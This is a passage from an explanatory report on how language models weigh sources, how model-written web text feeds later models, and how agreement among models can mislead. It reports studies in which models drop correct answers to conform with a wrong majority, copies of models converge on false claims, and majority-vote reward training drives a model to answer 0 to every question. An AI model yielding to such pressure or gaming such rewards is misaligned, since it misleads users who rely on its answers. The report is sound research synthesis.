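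In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings, some with the first tag and some with the second, but no questions about them. This time the definitions from both sources were correct. The researchers then asked the model about the new people. It did better on those whose definitions had the first tag, so it had learned more from the source that had been reliable before. The difference was small but statistically significant. It first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters, tended to be larger in bigger models, and also appeared in Llama 2 7B.

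The researchers then made the tags less reliable. When each source was right half the time, the model treated them alike. When the first was right 95% of the time and the second only 5%, the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It accepted false definitions from the reliable source more readily than true ones from the unreliable source, even though its training data included answers that contradicted the false definitions. A model can therefore easily learn the rare mistakes of a source that is usually right.

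When the researchers asked directly for a person's name, the model did even better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers have no firm explanation, but the model may have learned mainly to discount the unreliable source. On the same test, the effect appeared only when the person's name came at the end of the definition.

Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the sources differently. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect it did so because, in the first stage, learning a reliable definition and learning the matching answers required similar changes to the model's internal numbers. A new definition with the same tag may then produce changes that also help with questions the model has not seen. Their measurements fit this idea, but the researchers couldn't establish why the changes are similar.

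These experiments used artificial data, in which a source was reliable if it agreed with the question-and-answer documents. In a real corpus, the documents that a source agrees with may also be wrong. The researchers warn that a model could come to trust conspiracy theories because common misunderstandings seem to support them. People can sometimes avoid this mistake because they get outside feedback, which a model in pretraining does not. In one experiment by Schultner and colleagues, participants learned from their own poor rewards to avoid options that rewarded other people well.

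### Truthful authors and formal writing

Most web pages have no reliable tag, so a model would have to recognise a trustworthy source from the writing itself. Joshi, Rando and colleagues suggest in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2024) that models do this by grouping authors. Truthful authors may share features such as a scientific style or a habit of citing evidence. A model that represents them as one type of author, or persona, could write as that type would, even on a subject that few of them had covered.

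Joshi and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence. They examined a model's internal numbers after it had read a question and could predict better than chance whether its answer would be true. When they trained a model to give true answers on some topics, it also became more truthful on others.

Both results may also have a simpler explanation. True answers in TruthfulQA tend to sound alike, so the model may only have learned to give cautious or negative answers. The researchers therefore ran a third experiment with invented arithmetic, where tone could not help. Truthfulness carried over to new cases only if the training data contained authors who were reliable across operations. Real authors are less consistent. A doctor who is careful about medicine may be careless about law, and a model that put the doctor in a general "truthful" group would give too much weight to what they wrote about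 law.

When claims conflict, models also favour good style. For *Formality is Favored* (2024), Li, Cao and colleagues trained models on contradictory statements written in different ways. The models tended to adopt the version in formal text, or the one with fewer spelling mistakes, and larger models did so more strongly. This may be sensible, since an encyclopedia is usually more accurate than an angry forum post. But style is easy to imitate. The hoax Wikipedia article about the toaster was in the right style, and a chatbot can now rewrite a rumour as an encyclopedia entry in seconds. Jiménez and Mesoudi make the same point about a confident manner, and consider other people's deference harder to fake.

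Li and colleagues found that models favored text with a particular feature if such text usually agreed with most of the corpus. The researchers could create or remove these preferences by changing how often it agreed. Learning which sources to trust is therefore partly another way of following the majority.

Suppose the most common answer in a corpus is true for 80 out of 100 questions and a popular misconception for the other 20. A website that is always right agrees with the majority 80 times, while one that always repeats the majority agrees 100 times. A model that ranks websites by agreement would therefore place the second site above the first. It would still rank both above a site that makes scattered mistakes on half the questions. Agreement is a good way to detect careless sources, but it penalizes sources that correct popular misconceptions.

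### When should a trusted minority win?

Suppose a medical reference site gives one answer to a yes-or-no question and several blogs give the other. The site is right 90% of the time and each blog 60%, all independently, and the two answers were equally likely beforehand. The site's answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.9/0.1, or 9. Each blog multiplies the odds of the other answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Five blogs together multiply them by 7.6 and six by 11.4, so the site should outweigh five blogs but not six.

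If there is a 20% chance that the site is no better than a coin toss on this subject, its overall reliability falls to 82% and its factor from 9 to 4.6. It then outweighs three blogs but not four. Reading more pages from the same site would help settle this doubt only if they showed how reliable it is on that subject.

Copying among the blogs has the opposite effect. If the site really is 90% reliable, ten independent blogs multiply the odds against its answer by 58, which lowers the answer's probability to 13.5%. But if the ten blogs copied their answer from two independent originals, the factor is only 2.25, and the probability is 80%.

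Repeating trusted pages can't distinguish these two cases. If developers include the site's page eight times and each blog once, the site's answer makes up 8 of 18 passages. A model that matches frequencies would give that answer a 44% probability in both cases, which is too high if the blogs are independent and too low if they copied.

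## What happens when model-written text enters the training data?

Language models now write a substantial part of the new text on the web, and later models learn from some of it. Rare claims tend to disappear by chance when text is copied repeatedly, whether or not they are true. If models also repeat majority claims more often than those claims appear in their training data, a common mistake can become so dominant that it survives after most people have corrected it.

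### How much of the web do models write?

Recent estimates of the share of web text that is AI-generated range from 10% to 50%, largely because researchers counted different things. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) searched 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in many languages for text that a model had written or edited. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied English websites as they looked when the Internet Archive first saved them. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026), by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only new English articles and counts those that a model mostly wrote.

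| Study | What it counted | Date | Share from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with at least 500 characters of text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, English only | August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
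| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles | Early 2026 | 50% |

Models have written a smaller share of all pages in Common Crawl than of new ones, because it still contains many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Graphite found that the model-written share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. The share of all pages can still rise, and Visokay and colleagues found that it has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025.

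The gap between 33% and 10% for English pages is harder to explain, because both teams relied mainly on the same detector, Open Pangram. Detectors miss some model-written pages and wrongly flag some human ones. If we know how often each happens, we can correct for it:

true share = (flagged share − false alarms) / (hits − false alarms)

Here "hits" is the share of model-written pages that the detector flags, and "false alarms" is the share of human-written pages that it flags. Open Pangram flagged about 73% of fully model-written English in tests and about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for these rates raises Pew's 10% to about 13%, still far below 33%. The two teams also used different detector thresholds and different parts of each page, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

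Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate correction that let error rates vary by type of page. This mattered because, at their threshold, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages archived before 2022 but 28.5% of bilingual ones. In other languages it detected only 36% of model-written test texts, so their estimate of 17% for non-English pages is less certain than the English one.

Pew Research Center compared Open Pangram with a commercial detector from the same company. The two agreed on 96% of pages, though high agreement is easy to reach when most pages show no sign of AI. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.61. Pew's 35% figure is based only on the 10% to 15% of pages that gave a publication date, which may not be typical of new pages.

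Graphite averaged the results of three detectors. Each wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and, on average, missed less than 2% of articles that Graphite generated with three recent models. Graphite didn't test the detectors on model-written drafts that a person later edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles are no longer purely human or purely AI.

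These figures don't measure what share of claims come from models. A model may polish an article whose author checked every fact, and a person may restate in their own words what a chatbot told them. Developers also don't train on a random sample of the web. Visokay and colleagues found model-written text on 27.5% of pages from the least linked-to sites but only 11.6% of pages from the most linked-to ones. The figure was about 6% for .gov and .edu sites and 29.5% for .com sites. A filter that favours widely linked or official sites would therefore lower the share of model-written text in the training data.

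Dolezal and colleagues also studied accuracy, using a model to extract factual claims from their sample and paying 50 people to check them. Months with more model-written text did not have significantly more false claims, although 75% of the Americans they surveyed felt that they were seeing more false claims. A comparison between months could easily miss a small effect, and it can't show whether the model-written sites were more or less accurate than the others. The average similarity in meaning was 33% higher among model-written sites than among human-written ones.

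### How rare claims disappear by chance

Suppose that a model matches the frequencies in its corpus exactly and then writes the text that the next model will learn from. One round of training and writing is a generation. A claim, word or phrase with frequency *p* still has an expected frequency of *p* in the new text. But if the new text consists of *M* independent samples, the probability that it doesn't appear at all is

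(1 − p)^M

An item with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in 10,000 samples, a 37% chance of appearing exactly once, and a 26% chance of appearing more than once. The increases in the last case balance the losses in the first, so its average frequency stays at 1 in 10,000.

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that this is the same process as genetic drift, in which a rare gene can die out simply because the few animals that carry it happen to leave no offspring. If the new text replaces the whole corpus, a missing form is gone for good. If it replaces only a fraction *α*, the form survives in the older text. The variance of its frequency after one generation is

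α²p(1 − p) / M

Drift hardly affects common claims. With 10,000 samples and full replacement, a claim at 60% typically moves by about half a percentage point per generation. If two answers started evenly split, one would disappear after about 14,000 generations on average.

Real corpora have trillions of tokens, but for any one question, only the number of relevant passages matters. Suppose a model writes 100 passages about a local election, and a particular detail has a 1% chance of appearing in each. There is a 37% chance that none of the passages includes it. Specialist knowledge, such as the hospital abbreviation AVSS, is more likely to be lost this way than anything a newspaper prints every week.

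Drift removes rare mistakes as readily as rare correct answers, so it would improve a corpus whose rare claims were mostly mistakes and damage one in which only a few experts were right. Riis's theorem also covers an infinitely large corpus, where there is no sampling error. A vast range of different texts would then reproduce themselves exactly, so matching frequencies wouldn't move a corpus towards the truth either.

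The theorem concerns simple models that count sequences of words and assign zero probability to any sequence they haven't seen. When Riis repeatedly trained such a model on its own imitations of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, rare three-word sequences vanished and the writing became more generic. A modern language model could reinvent a phrase that had been lost from its training data, but it could recover a lost birthday only by a lucky guess.

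Low temperatures make the loss much faster because they also lower the expected frequency. At a temperature of 0.5, a claim with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 and only one competing claim has about a 1 in 100 million chance of appearing in each sample.

### Model collapse and the value of old text

Early studies followed a single model that learned repeatedly from its own output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that the rare parts of the original data disappear first and quality declines afterwards, a process researchers call model collapse.

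In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) describe a simple remedy of keeping some of the earlier human text. In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) cite a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that models avoid collapse if each generation's text is added to the existing data and nothing is discarded.

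Riis's formula for the variance helps explain why. Suppose that every generation writes as much text as the original corpus contained. The first batch makes up half of the accumulated data, the second a third, the third a quarter and so on. The total variance is then at most p(1 − p)/M multiplied by

1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

This sum never exceeds 0.645, however many terms we add, so any number of generations of accumulation causes less drift than one generation of full replacement. The original text also stays in the corpus, so nothing in it can disappear, though the original text's share keeps shrinking.

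Accumulation describes the web fairly well, since old pages mostly stay online as new ones appear. But developers can't always train on everything. Liu and Han also cite work by Kazdan and colleagues in which performance declined slowly when each generation trained on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. In *Strong model collapse* (2025), Dohmatob and colleagues report collapse even when only a small fraction of the data is synthetic.

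Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, counted eight definitions in the literature. A model that has lost rare phrases but still answers questions well has collapsed under only some of them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, mention a 2023 experiment in which the output became less diverse but remained correct.

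Most of this research measures diversity or how well a model predicts text, rather than truth. If 100 articles all give the right date for a battle, the corpus has no diversity on that point, and this is harmless. Losing diversity does harm when the correct answer disappears, or when the remaining agreement makes a doubtful claim look settled.

### When models exaggerate the majority

Drift leaves average frequencies alone, but conformity changes them. The following model is an invented illustration with no data behind it. Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that a share *x* of the current text gives the correct one. People write a share *h* of the next generation's text, and a fraction *H* of what they write is correct. Models write the rest. They copy the current text with a conformity strength of 2, as they would at a temperature of 0.5. Each generation's text replaces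 the last, so

next x = hH + (1 − h) × x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

Suppose people write half the text and are right 40% of the time, and that 40% of the current text is correct. Models trained on the current text are right 31% of the time. In the next round, people contribute 20 percentage points of correct text and models about 15, so the share of correct text falls to 35%. It falls to 32% and then 29% in the following two rounds, and eventually settles at 25%. If people write only 30% of the text, it settles at about 14%.

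Now suppose that new evidence changes people's minds, and 60% of what they write becomes correct.

| Share of new text by people | Correct text while people are 40% correct | Correct text after people become 60% correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 40% | 19% | 81% |
| 30% | 14% | 25% |

In the first two rows, the corpus follows people's change of mind and exaggerates it. In the last row, it gets stuck, with three-quarters of the text still wrong even though most people are now right.

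This happens because the corpus in the last row has two stable states. If less than 42% of the text is correct when people change their minds, the models repeat the old mistake often enough to hold the correct share at 25%. If more than 42% is correct, the models amplify the truth and the share climbs to 86%. The result therefore depends on how much of the corpus was correct beforehand, even if people write the same proportion of the text with the same accuracy. To move a corpus out of the 25% state, people would have to write more than about a third of the new text or become more accurate.

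A short calculation shows when a corpus can get stuck. Near an even split, a lead of one percentage point in the current text becomes a lead of *s* points in what the models write, where *s* is the strength of conformity. The models' text makes up a share 1 − h of the next generation. If s(1 − h) is greater than 1, a small lead can grow without any help from people. Two stable states are therefore possible only when

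h < 1 − 1/s

With *s* = 2, this means people write less than half of the text, and with *s* = 10, less than 90%. If people wrote half the text and were right 60% of the time, the correct share could stay at 30% with *s* = 10. With unbiased copying (*s* = 1), the corpus instead eventually matches what people write, as long as they write something, although it takes longer when they write less.

In the earlier examples from cultural evolution, populations whose members copied the majority of three people got stuck in the same way when too few members observed the world for themselves.

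Keeping old text in the corpus slows this process but doesn't prevent it. Suppose people stop writing when 40% of the text is correct. If each generation replaces the last, less than 1% is correct after four generations. If all the text stays in the corpus and each generation adds as much as the original contained, 25% is correct after four generations and 14% after ten. Old text protects a corpus much better from random losses than from a steady shift in one direction.

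Real corpora could fare better or worse than this model predicts. Post-training has taught assistants to contradict many popular misconceptions, so the text they write can correct errors on the web instead of making them more common. But the model assumes that people's accuracy doesn't depend on what they read. If they learn from chatbots, *H* will fall as the corpus gets worse. The model is most relevant to questions that few people check and that nobody has trained assistants to answer, such as the origin of the electric toaster.

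### Chains of learners

A model's own leanings can matter as much as conformity. Researchers in cultural evolution study the effect of learners' leanings through iterated learning, in which each learner teaches the next. According to Guo and colleagues, Tom Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved in 2007 that in some such chains, what the first learner was taught is gradually lost.

Their learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible answers before seeing any evidence, and updates it on the evidence to get a posterior. The learner then samples an answer from the posterior and produces examples for the next learner. Over many generations, the probability that a learner holds a given answer approaches that answer's prior probability.

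Suppose every learner starts out thinking rule A is 80% likely and rule B is 20% likely, although B is correct. Each learner sees one example, which points to its teacher's rule 90% of the time, and then teaches the next learner. The first teacher knows that B is correct, but the first learner still has a 37% chance of adopting A. That chance rises to 57% for the second learner and 77% for the fifth, then levels off at 80%. It would also level off at 80% if A were correct, because by then the learners' beliefs reflect only their initial leanings.

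More examples per generation would slow this, and new observations of the world in every generation would stop it. Experiments with people have produced similar results. In one by Kalish and colleagues, participants learned how two quantities were related, and each passed their answers on to the next participant. Within four generations the chains settled on a straight line sloping upwards, whatever relationship they started with.

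The closest thing a language model has to a prior is whatever it learns easily, and that might sometimes favour the truth. Krestnikov's largest models slightly preferred correct answers to random errors, so a chain of them might strengthen this preference. The models had no such preference when the errors followed a consistent rule, so a chain would have nothing to strengthen.

### A test over ten generations

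Guo and colleagues tested iterated learning on two open models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They began with 50,000 human-written passages. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 new passages, which the researchers used to train the next model. They started each time from the original pretrained model, so each generation influenced the next only through its text. They added no human text to the training data after the first generation.

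They compared three filters, which kept every passage, a random 70%, or the 70% that a larger model rated best. The larger model rated each passage on whether it could answer questions from the passage, whether the passage contradicted itself, and how well a summary preserved its meaning.

Their main measure was how consistently the text used similar grammar for similar meanings. For example, the score would be higher if sentences about one person giving something to another all followed the same pattern. These are the results for Llama 2:

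| Generation | No filter | Quality filter |
|---|---|---|
| Original human text | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Without a filter, the score rose for three generations and then fell well below its starting point. The random filter made no clear difference, and the score ended at 0.33. Only the quality filter kept the score high. Mistral's results were similar.

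Guo and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a theory about human language. Regular patterns are easier to learn, so repeated learning at first makes a language more systematic. If nobody needs to understand the result, learning keeps simplifying it until useful distinctions disappear. The quality filter partly replaces the need to be understood, because it rejects unclear passages.

An alternative explanation is that the first generations just tidied up messy human text. To check, the researchers started another chain from artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. Its score still rose, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. That counts against the tidying explanation, though a rise of 0.02 is small.

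Rare forms disappeared first, as in Riis's theorem. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions had kept 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Irregular English verb forms became 43% less frequent. Within three generations "wringed" was replacing "wrung", while the far more common "went" lasted until the end. The models' tendency to favor regular patterns added to the effect of drift here, consistently replacing a rare correct form with the same mistake.

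These results concern grammar, and the correct past tense of "wring" is whatever English speakers say. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to claims about the world, and its quality filter didn't check facts. The early rise is still a warning to anyone monitoring a training pipeline that improvement over a few generations doesn't guarantee improvement over ten.

The decline may not be inevitable, even without a filter. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that learners trained on generated data can settle on a stable, well-structured dataset. The prediction comes from a mathematical analysis of deep linear networks, which are much simpler than language models.

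### When one model writes most of the text

The web contains text from many models, but a few companies supply most of those models. If one model wrote most of a shared corpus, the others might start writing like it. Liu and Han tested this with eight small open models from six organizations. In each generation, all eight wrote text for a shared pool of 2,100 passages. Each model then trained on the whole pool, starting again from its original state.

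In one version of the experiment, every model wrote an equal share of the pool. In others, Microsoft's Phi-2 wrote 28%, 50% or 90% of it. After five generations, the other models' writing was no closer to Phi-2's in any of these versions than it was with equal shares.

All eight models changed in much the same direction. When each wrote an equal share of the pool, common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. Phi-2 mainly affected the speed of the change. When it wrote 90% of the pool, the group was about two and a half generations behind the group with equal shares. Phi-2 changed slowly when learning mostly from itself, so it kept supplying the others with text typical of an earlier generation. When it wrote half the pool, the delay was about one generation, whereas Qwen3-1.7B caused no delay at the same share. Adding human text also slowed the group.

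Whether the models used words like "the" more or less often depended on the software settings. Liu and Han had penalized words that a model had already used, and "the" is hard to avoid repeating. Without these penalties, the models used such words more and more, and began to repeat themselves. An apparently natural tendency of models that learn from each other can therefore be a side effect of how people generate the text.

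The models in this experiment also started afresh in every generation. Liu and Han suspect that models converge on a dominant supplier only if its influence can build up inside them. They point out that models did converge when Vu and colleagues kept training the same ones for 15 generations.

Liu and Han measured style, but a model can keep its own style while picking up another model's facts. If Phi-2 wrote 90% of the passages about some obscure event and made the same mistake in all of them, that mistake would have a corpus frequency of 90% despite coming from a single source.

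## Does agreement among models show that they are right?

Agreement among models is some evidence that an answer is right, but often much weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because models tend to make the same mistakes. They learn from overlapping web text by similar methods, and some are trained on the outputs of the same models. For example, one stage in training the reasoning version of Olmo 3 used text from just two other models. Models shown each other's answers also often copy them. If ten models each write a page stating a claim, and an eleventh approves all ten pages for a training corpus, all eleven may be making the same mistake.

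### When two models are both wrong

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. To find out whether models' mistakes are related, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. They counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option, using results from two public leaderboards:

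| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On questions that both models missed, almost every pair chose the same wrong option more often than random guessing would predict. Other things being equal, sharing a developer raised this rate by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm, and sharing a basic design raised it by nearly eight points on Hugging Face. But a Google model and one from another company, Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

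More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for these shared features. The researchers suggest that newer models may be converging, and cite evidence that different models represent information in similar ways. The questions may also explain some of the similarity. Accurate models answer the easy ones correctly, so their remaining mistakes are probably concentrated on questions with a tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong for some questions, so two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing a mistake.

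Shared mistakes also make models worse at checking other models' work. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overrating was sometimes especially large for models from the same company. A model used to remove false claims from a corpus would likewise miss any misconception it shared with the text's author.

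### What a vote among models adds

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Chance accounts for some of this, since each question had only three wrong options. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

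The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it would be a sensible choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But the models' average accuracy was 75%, and if they had made their mistakes independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Three independent models of average accuracy would have reached 84%, so by this measure the effective number of sources was about three. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a similar finding by Kohli, that a panel of nine leading models carried only about two votes' worth of independent information.

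At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues take this to mean that the group "knows" the answers but no vote can recover them. However, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is poor evidence of knowledge. Some of the hardest questions were also unfair. A few depended on a document the models had not seen, and one on a court ruling issued after their training data ended.

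A group of models can outperform its best member if someone first works out how much weight to give each model. Douven had 15 models estimate the probability of events that people had bet on in an online prediction market. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 questions that were settled after every model's training data ended. The weighted combinations were more accurate than any single model, the median, or a simple average. A linear formula did about as well as a small neural network. But fitting the weights required questions with known answers, and the models were still much less accurate than the human betting market.

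### Does mixing model families help?

Someone who wants a second opinion on a model's answer might reasonably ask a model from another company. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, that judged whether claims were true. They were most interested in false agreement, which occurs when two models accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *c*, the rate of false agreement is

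p₁p₂ + c × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces that share only to 8.2%, but halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

The measured benefit of mixing model families was just as small. In one test, a linear classifier read each model's judgement from its internal numbers. Pairs from different families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A more accurate model may therefore give a better second opinion than one that is merely from a different company.

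### Models that see each other's answers

In all of these tests, each model answered alone, so the shared mistakes must have come from training or from the questions. Conversation can add another source of agreement. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted Asch's experiment to four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model factual questions, kept the ones it answered correctly, and asked those again in a dialogue where one to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer.

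Every model conformed to some extent. One that had correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge switched to King's College when the other participants gave that answer. When the participants gave randomly chosen answers instead, adding more participants made little difference to the model tested, so it had been responding to their unanimity and not just to the dialogue format.

Models were more likely to conform on questions where they had been less confident. Llama 3 8B also conformed more on subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects. Adding a participant who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity, especially in the models most prone to it.

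Dissent doesn't always make a model less likely to conform. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025) placed a model in a group with six others. Llama 3 70B's conformity rate was 69.9% when all six agreed with each other and 32.6% when only three did. But Qwen2 72B conformed more often when one of the six dissented than when all six agreed.

An unsure model can reasonably defer to others if they are usually right. Zhu and colleagues had the majority give a wrong answer to every factual question, so their results can't show whether conformity would do more harm than good in ordinary use.

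Newer models conform too, at least when several answers are plausible. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill in a missing word in ten sentences. Each model completed each sentence 100 times alone and 100 times after seeing what other supposed participants had chosen. When the others preferred a word that the model sometimes used when alone, that word's share of the model's answers rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and 49 points with ten. Most of the increase came with the first five participants.

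With ten participants, the shift was 30 points for words the model had not used but that were close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for words with a very different meaning. These sentences had no single correct answer. If factual questions work the same way, agreement among other models would barely shift a model towards an absurd claim but could shift it a lot towards a popular misconception, because popular misconceptions are plausible.

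### How a large group becomes unanimous

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) showed in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that many copies of a model can reach complete agreement even when there is no correct answer. The copies played a naming game in randomly chosen pairs. In each round, both players chose one of two words, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each player remembered its last five rounds. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to choose each word given every possible memory, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of different sizes.

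In one example, GPT-4o had almost no initial preference between "White" and "African". These were the chances that a whole group would settle on "African":

| Copies in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Chance plays a large part in small groups, where an early lead for either word can decide the outcome. In large groups, random differences average out, and how the model responds to past rounds determines the outcome. Those responses can reverse the model's initial preference. Llama 3.1 preferred "straight" to "gay" when it had no memory of earlier rounds, but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Someone who knew how the model responds could predict the choice of a group of 1,000, so by Barnett's reasoning about dependent opinions, the group's unanimity would add no evidence.

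The naming game rewards matching, but models may also lead each other to false beliefs without that reward. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) used 73,080 exchanges to measure how eight small models changed their confidence in a claim after reading another's opinion. The claims included popular myths, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. In simulations of 10,000 copies, four of the eight models ended up confidently accepting false claims, regardless of which copies were connected. Each exchange tended to raise confidence slightly, and these increases added up. These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the copies couldn't look anything up, so larger models with access to evidence might do better.

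### Asking one model many times

Voting can also be applied to a single model's answers. In self-consistency, a method published in 2023, a model answers the same question several times and software picks the most common final answer. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe this as more accurate than generating a single answer. It works like List and Goodin's plurality votes, so asking more times helps if the model's mistakes are scattered, but not if one mistake is more common than the correct answer.

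Researchers have also trained models on the results of such votes. At first, models usually learned to imitate their own majority answers in just one or a few rounds. In 2025, researchers began to repeat the vote throughout training and use it as a reward. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded the model for agreeing with it. They trained on the test questions themselves, but without the answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy changed as follows:

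| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

The method didn't help everywhere. On the science test, the model started only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, so its majority answers probably gave it little to learn from. Another model, Mistral-Nemo, fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

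In one experiment, a model ended up more accurate than its own majority vote had been before training, even though the method used no outside information. This may be because training on one question changes how a model handles others. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a model separately on six problems where the answer that earned the highest reward was mostly wrong. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. These runs rewarded confidence instead of agreement with a vote, but both methods strengthen what a model already prefers.

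### Why the gains don't last

He and colleagues explain this strengthening with a simple calculation. If a model fully adapted to the reward in each round of training, the odds of its most common answer would grow by a constant factor per round. Suppose that 40% of a model's answers to a question make the same mistake, 35% are correct and the rest are scattered, and that each round doubles the odds of the most common answer. Over three rounds, the shared mistake rises to 57%, 73% and then 84%, while the correct answer falls to 25%, 16% and 9%. If the correct answer had started at 40% and the mistake at 35%, the correct answer would have risen just as fast. Real training shifts the answers in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round.

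In the researchers' main experiment, training on the majority answer at first matched or beat training on correct answers. The model's answers then agreed with each other more and more while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, this happened after about 1,000 training steps.

Shafayat and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier. At its peak, their version of the method roughly doubled a model's accuracy. On one large set of problems, accuracy then started to fall after 400 to 600 steps, although a model trained on correct answers kept improving. Eventually the model gave nearly the same final answer to every question, which made it easy for its attempts to agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar, then gave its final answer as 0. That answer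 received the full reward because every other attempt also ended in 0.

Stopping training early avoids much of the damage, but developers need some questions with known answers to choose when to stop. They can also reward unusual answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) studied a simplified model of training on a single question. They proved that unless this reward is large enough, training almost always ends with whichever answer was most common at the start. A reward that treats all answers alike can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer the most common.

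In one experiment with mathematics problems, adding a bonus for rare answers during training raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but lowered the chance that a single attempt was correct. The bonus is therefore most useful when there is a separate way to identify the correct attempt.

Drawing more samples from a model reduces only some of the error in its majority answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides this error into two parts. The first arises when a small sample happens to put a wrong answer first, and a larger sample reduces it. The second arises when the model's most common answer is itself wrong, and detecting it generally requires outside information.

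### Measuring what agreement is worth

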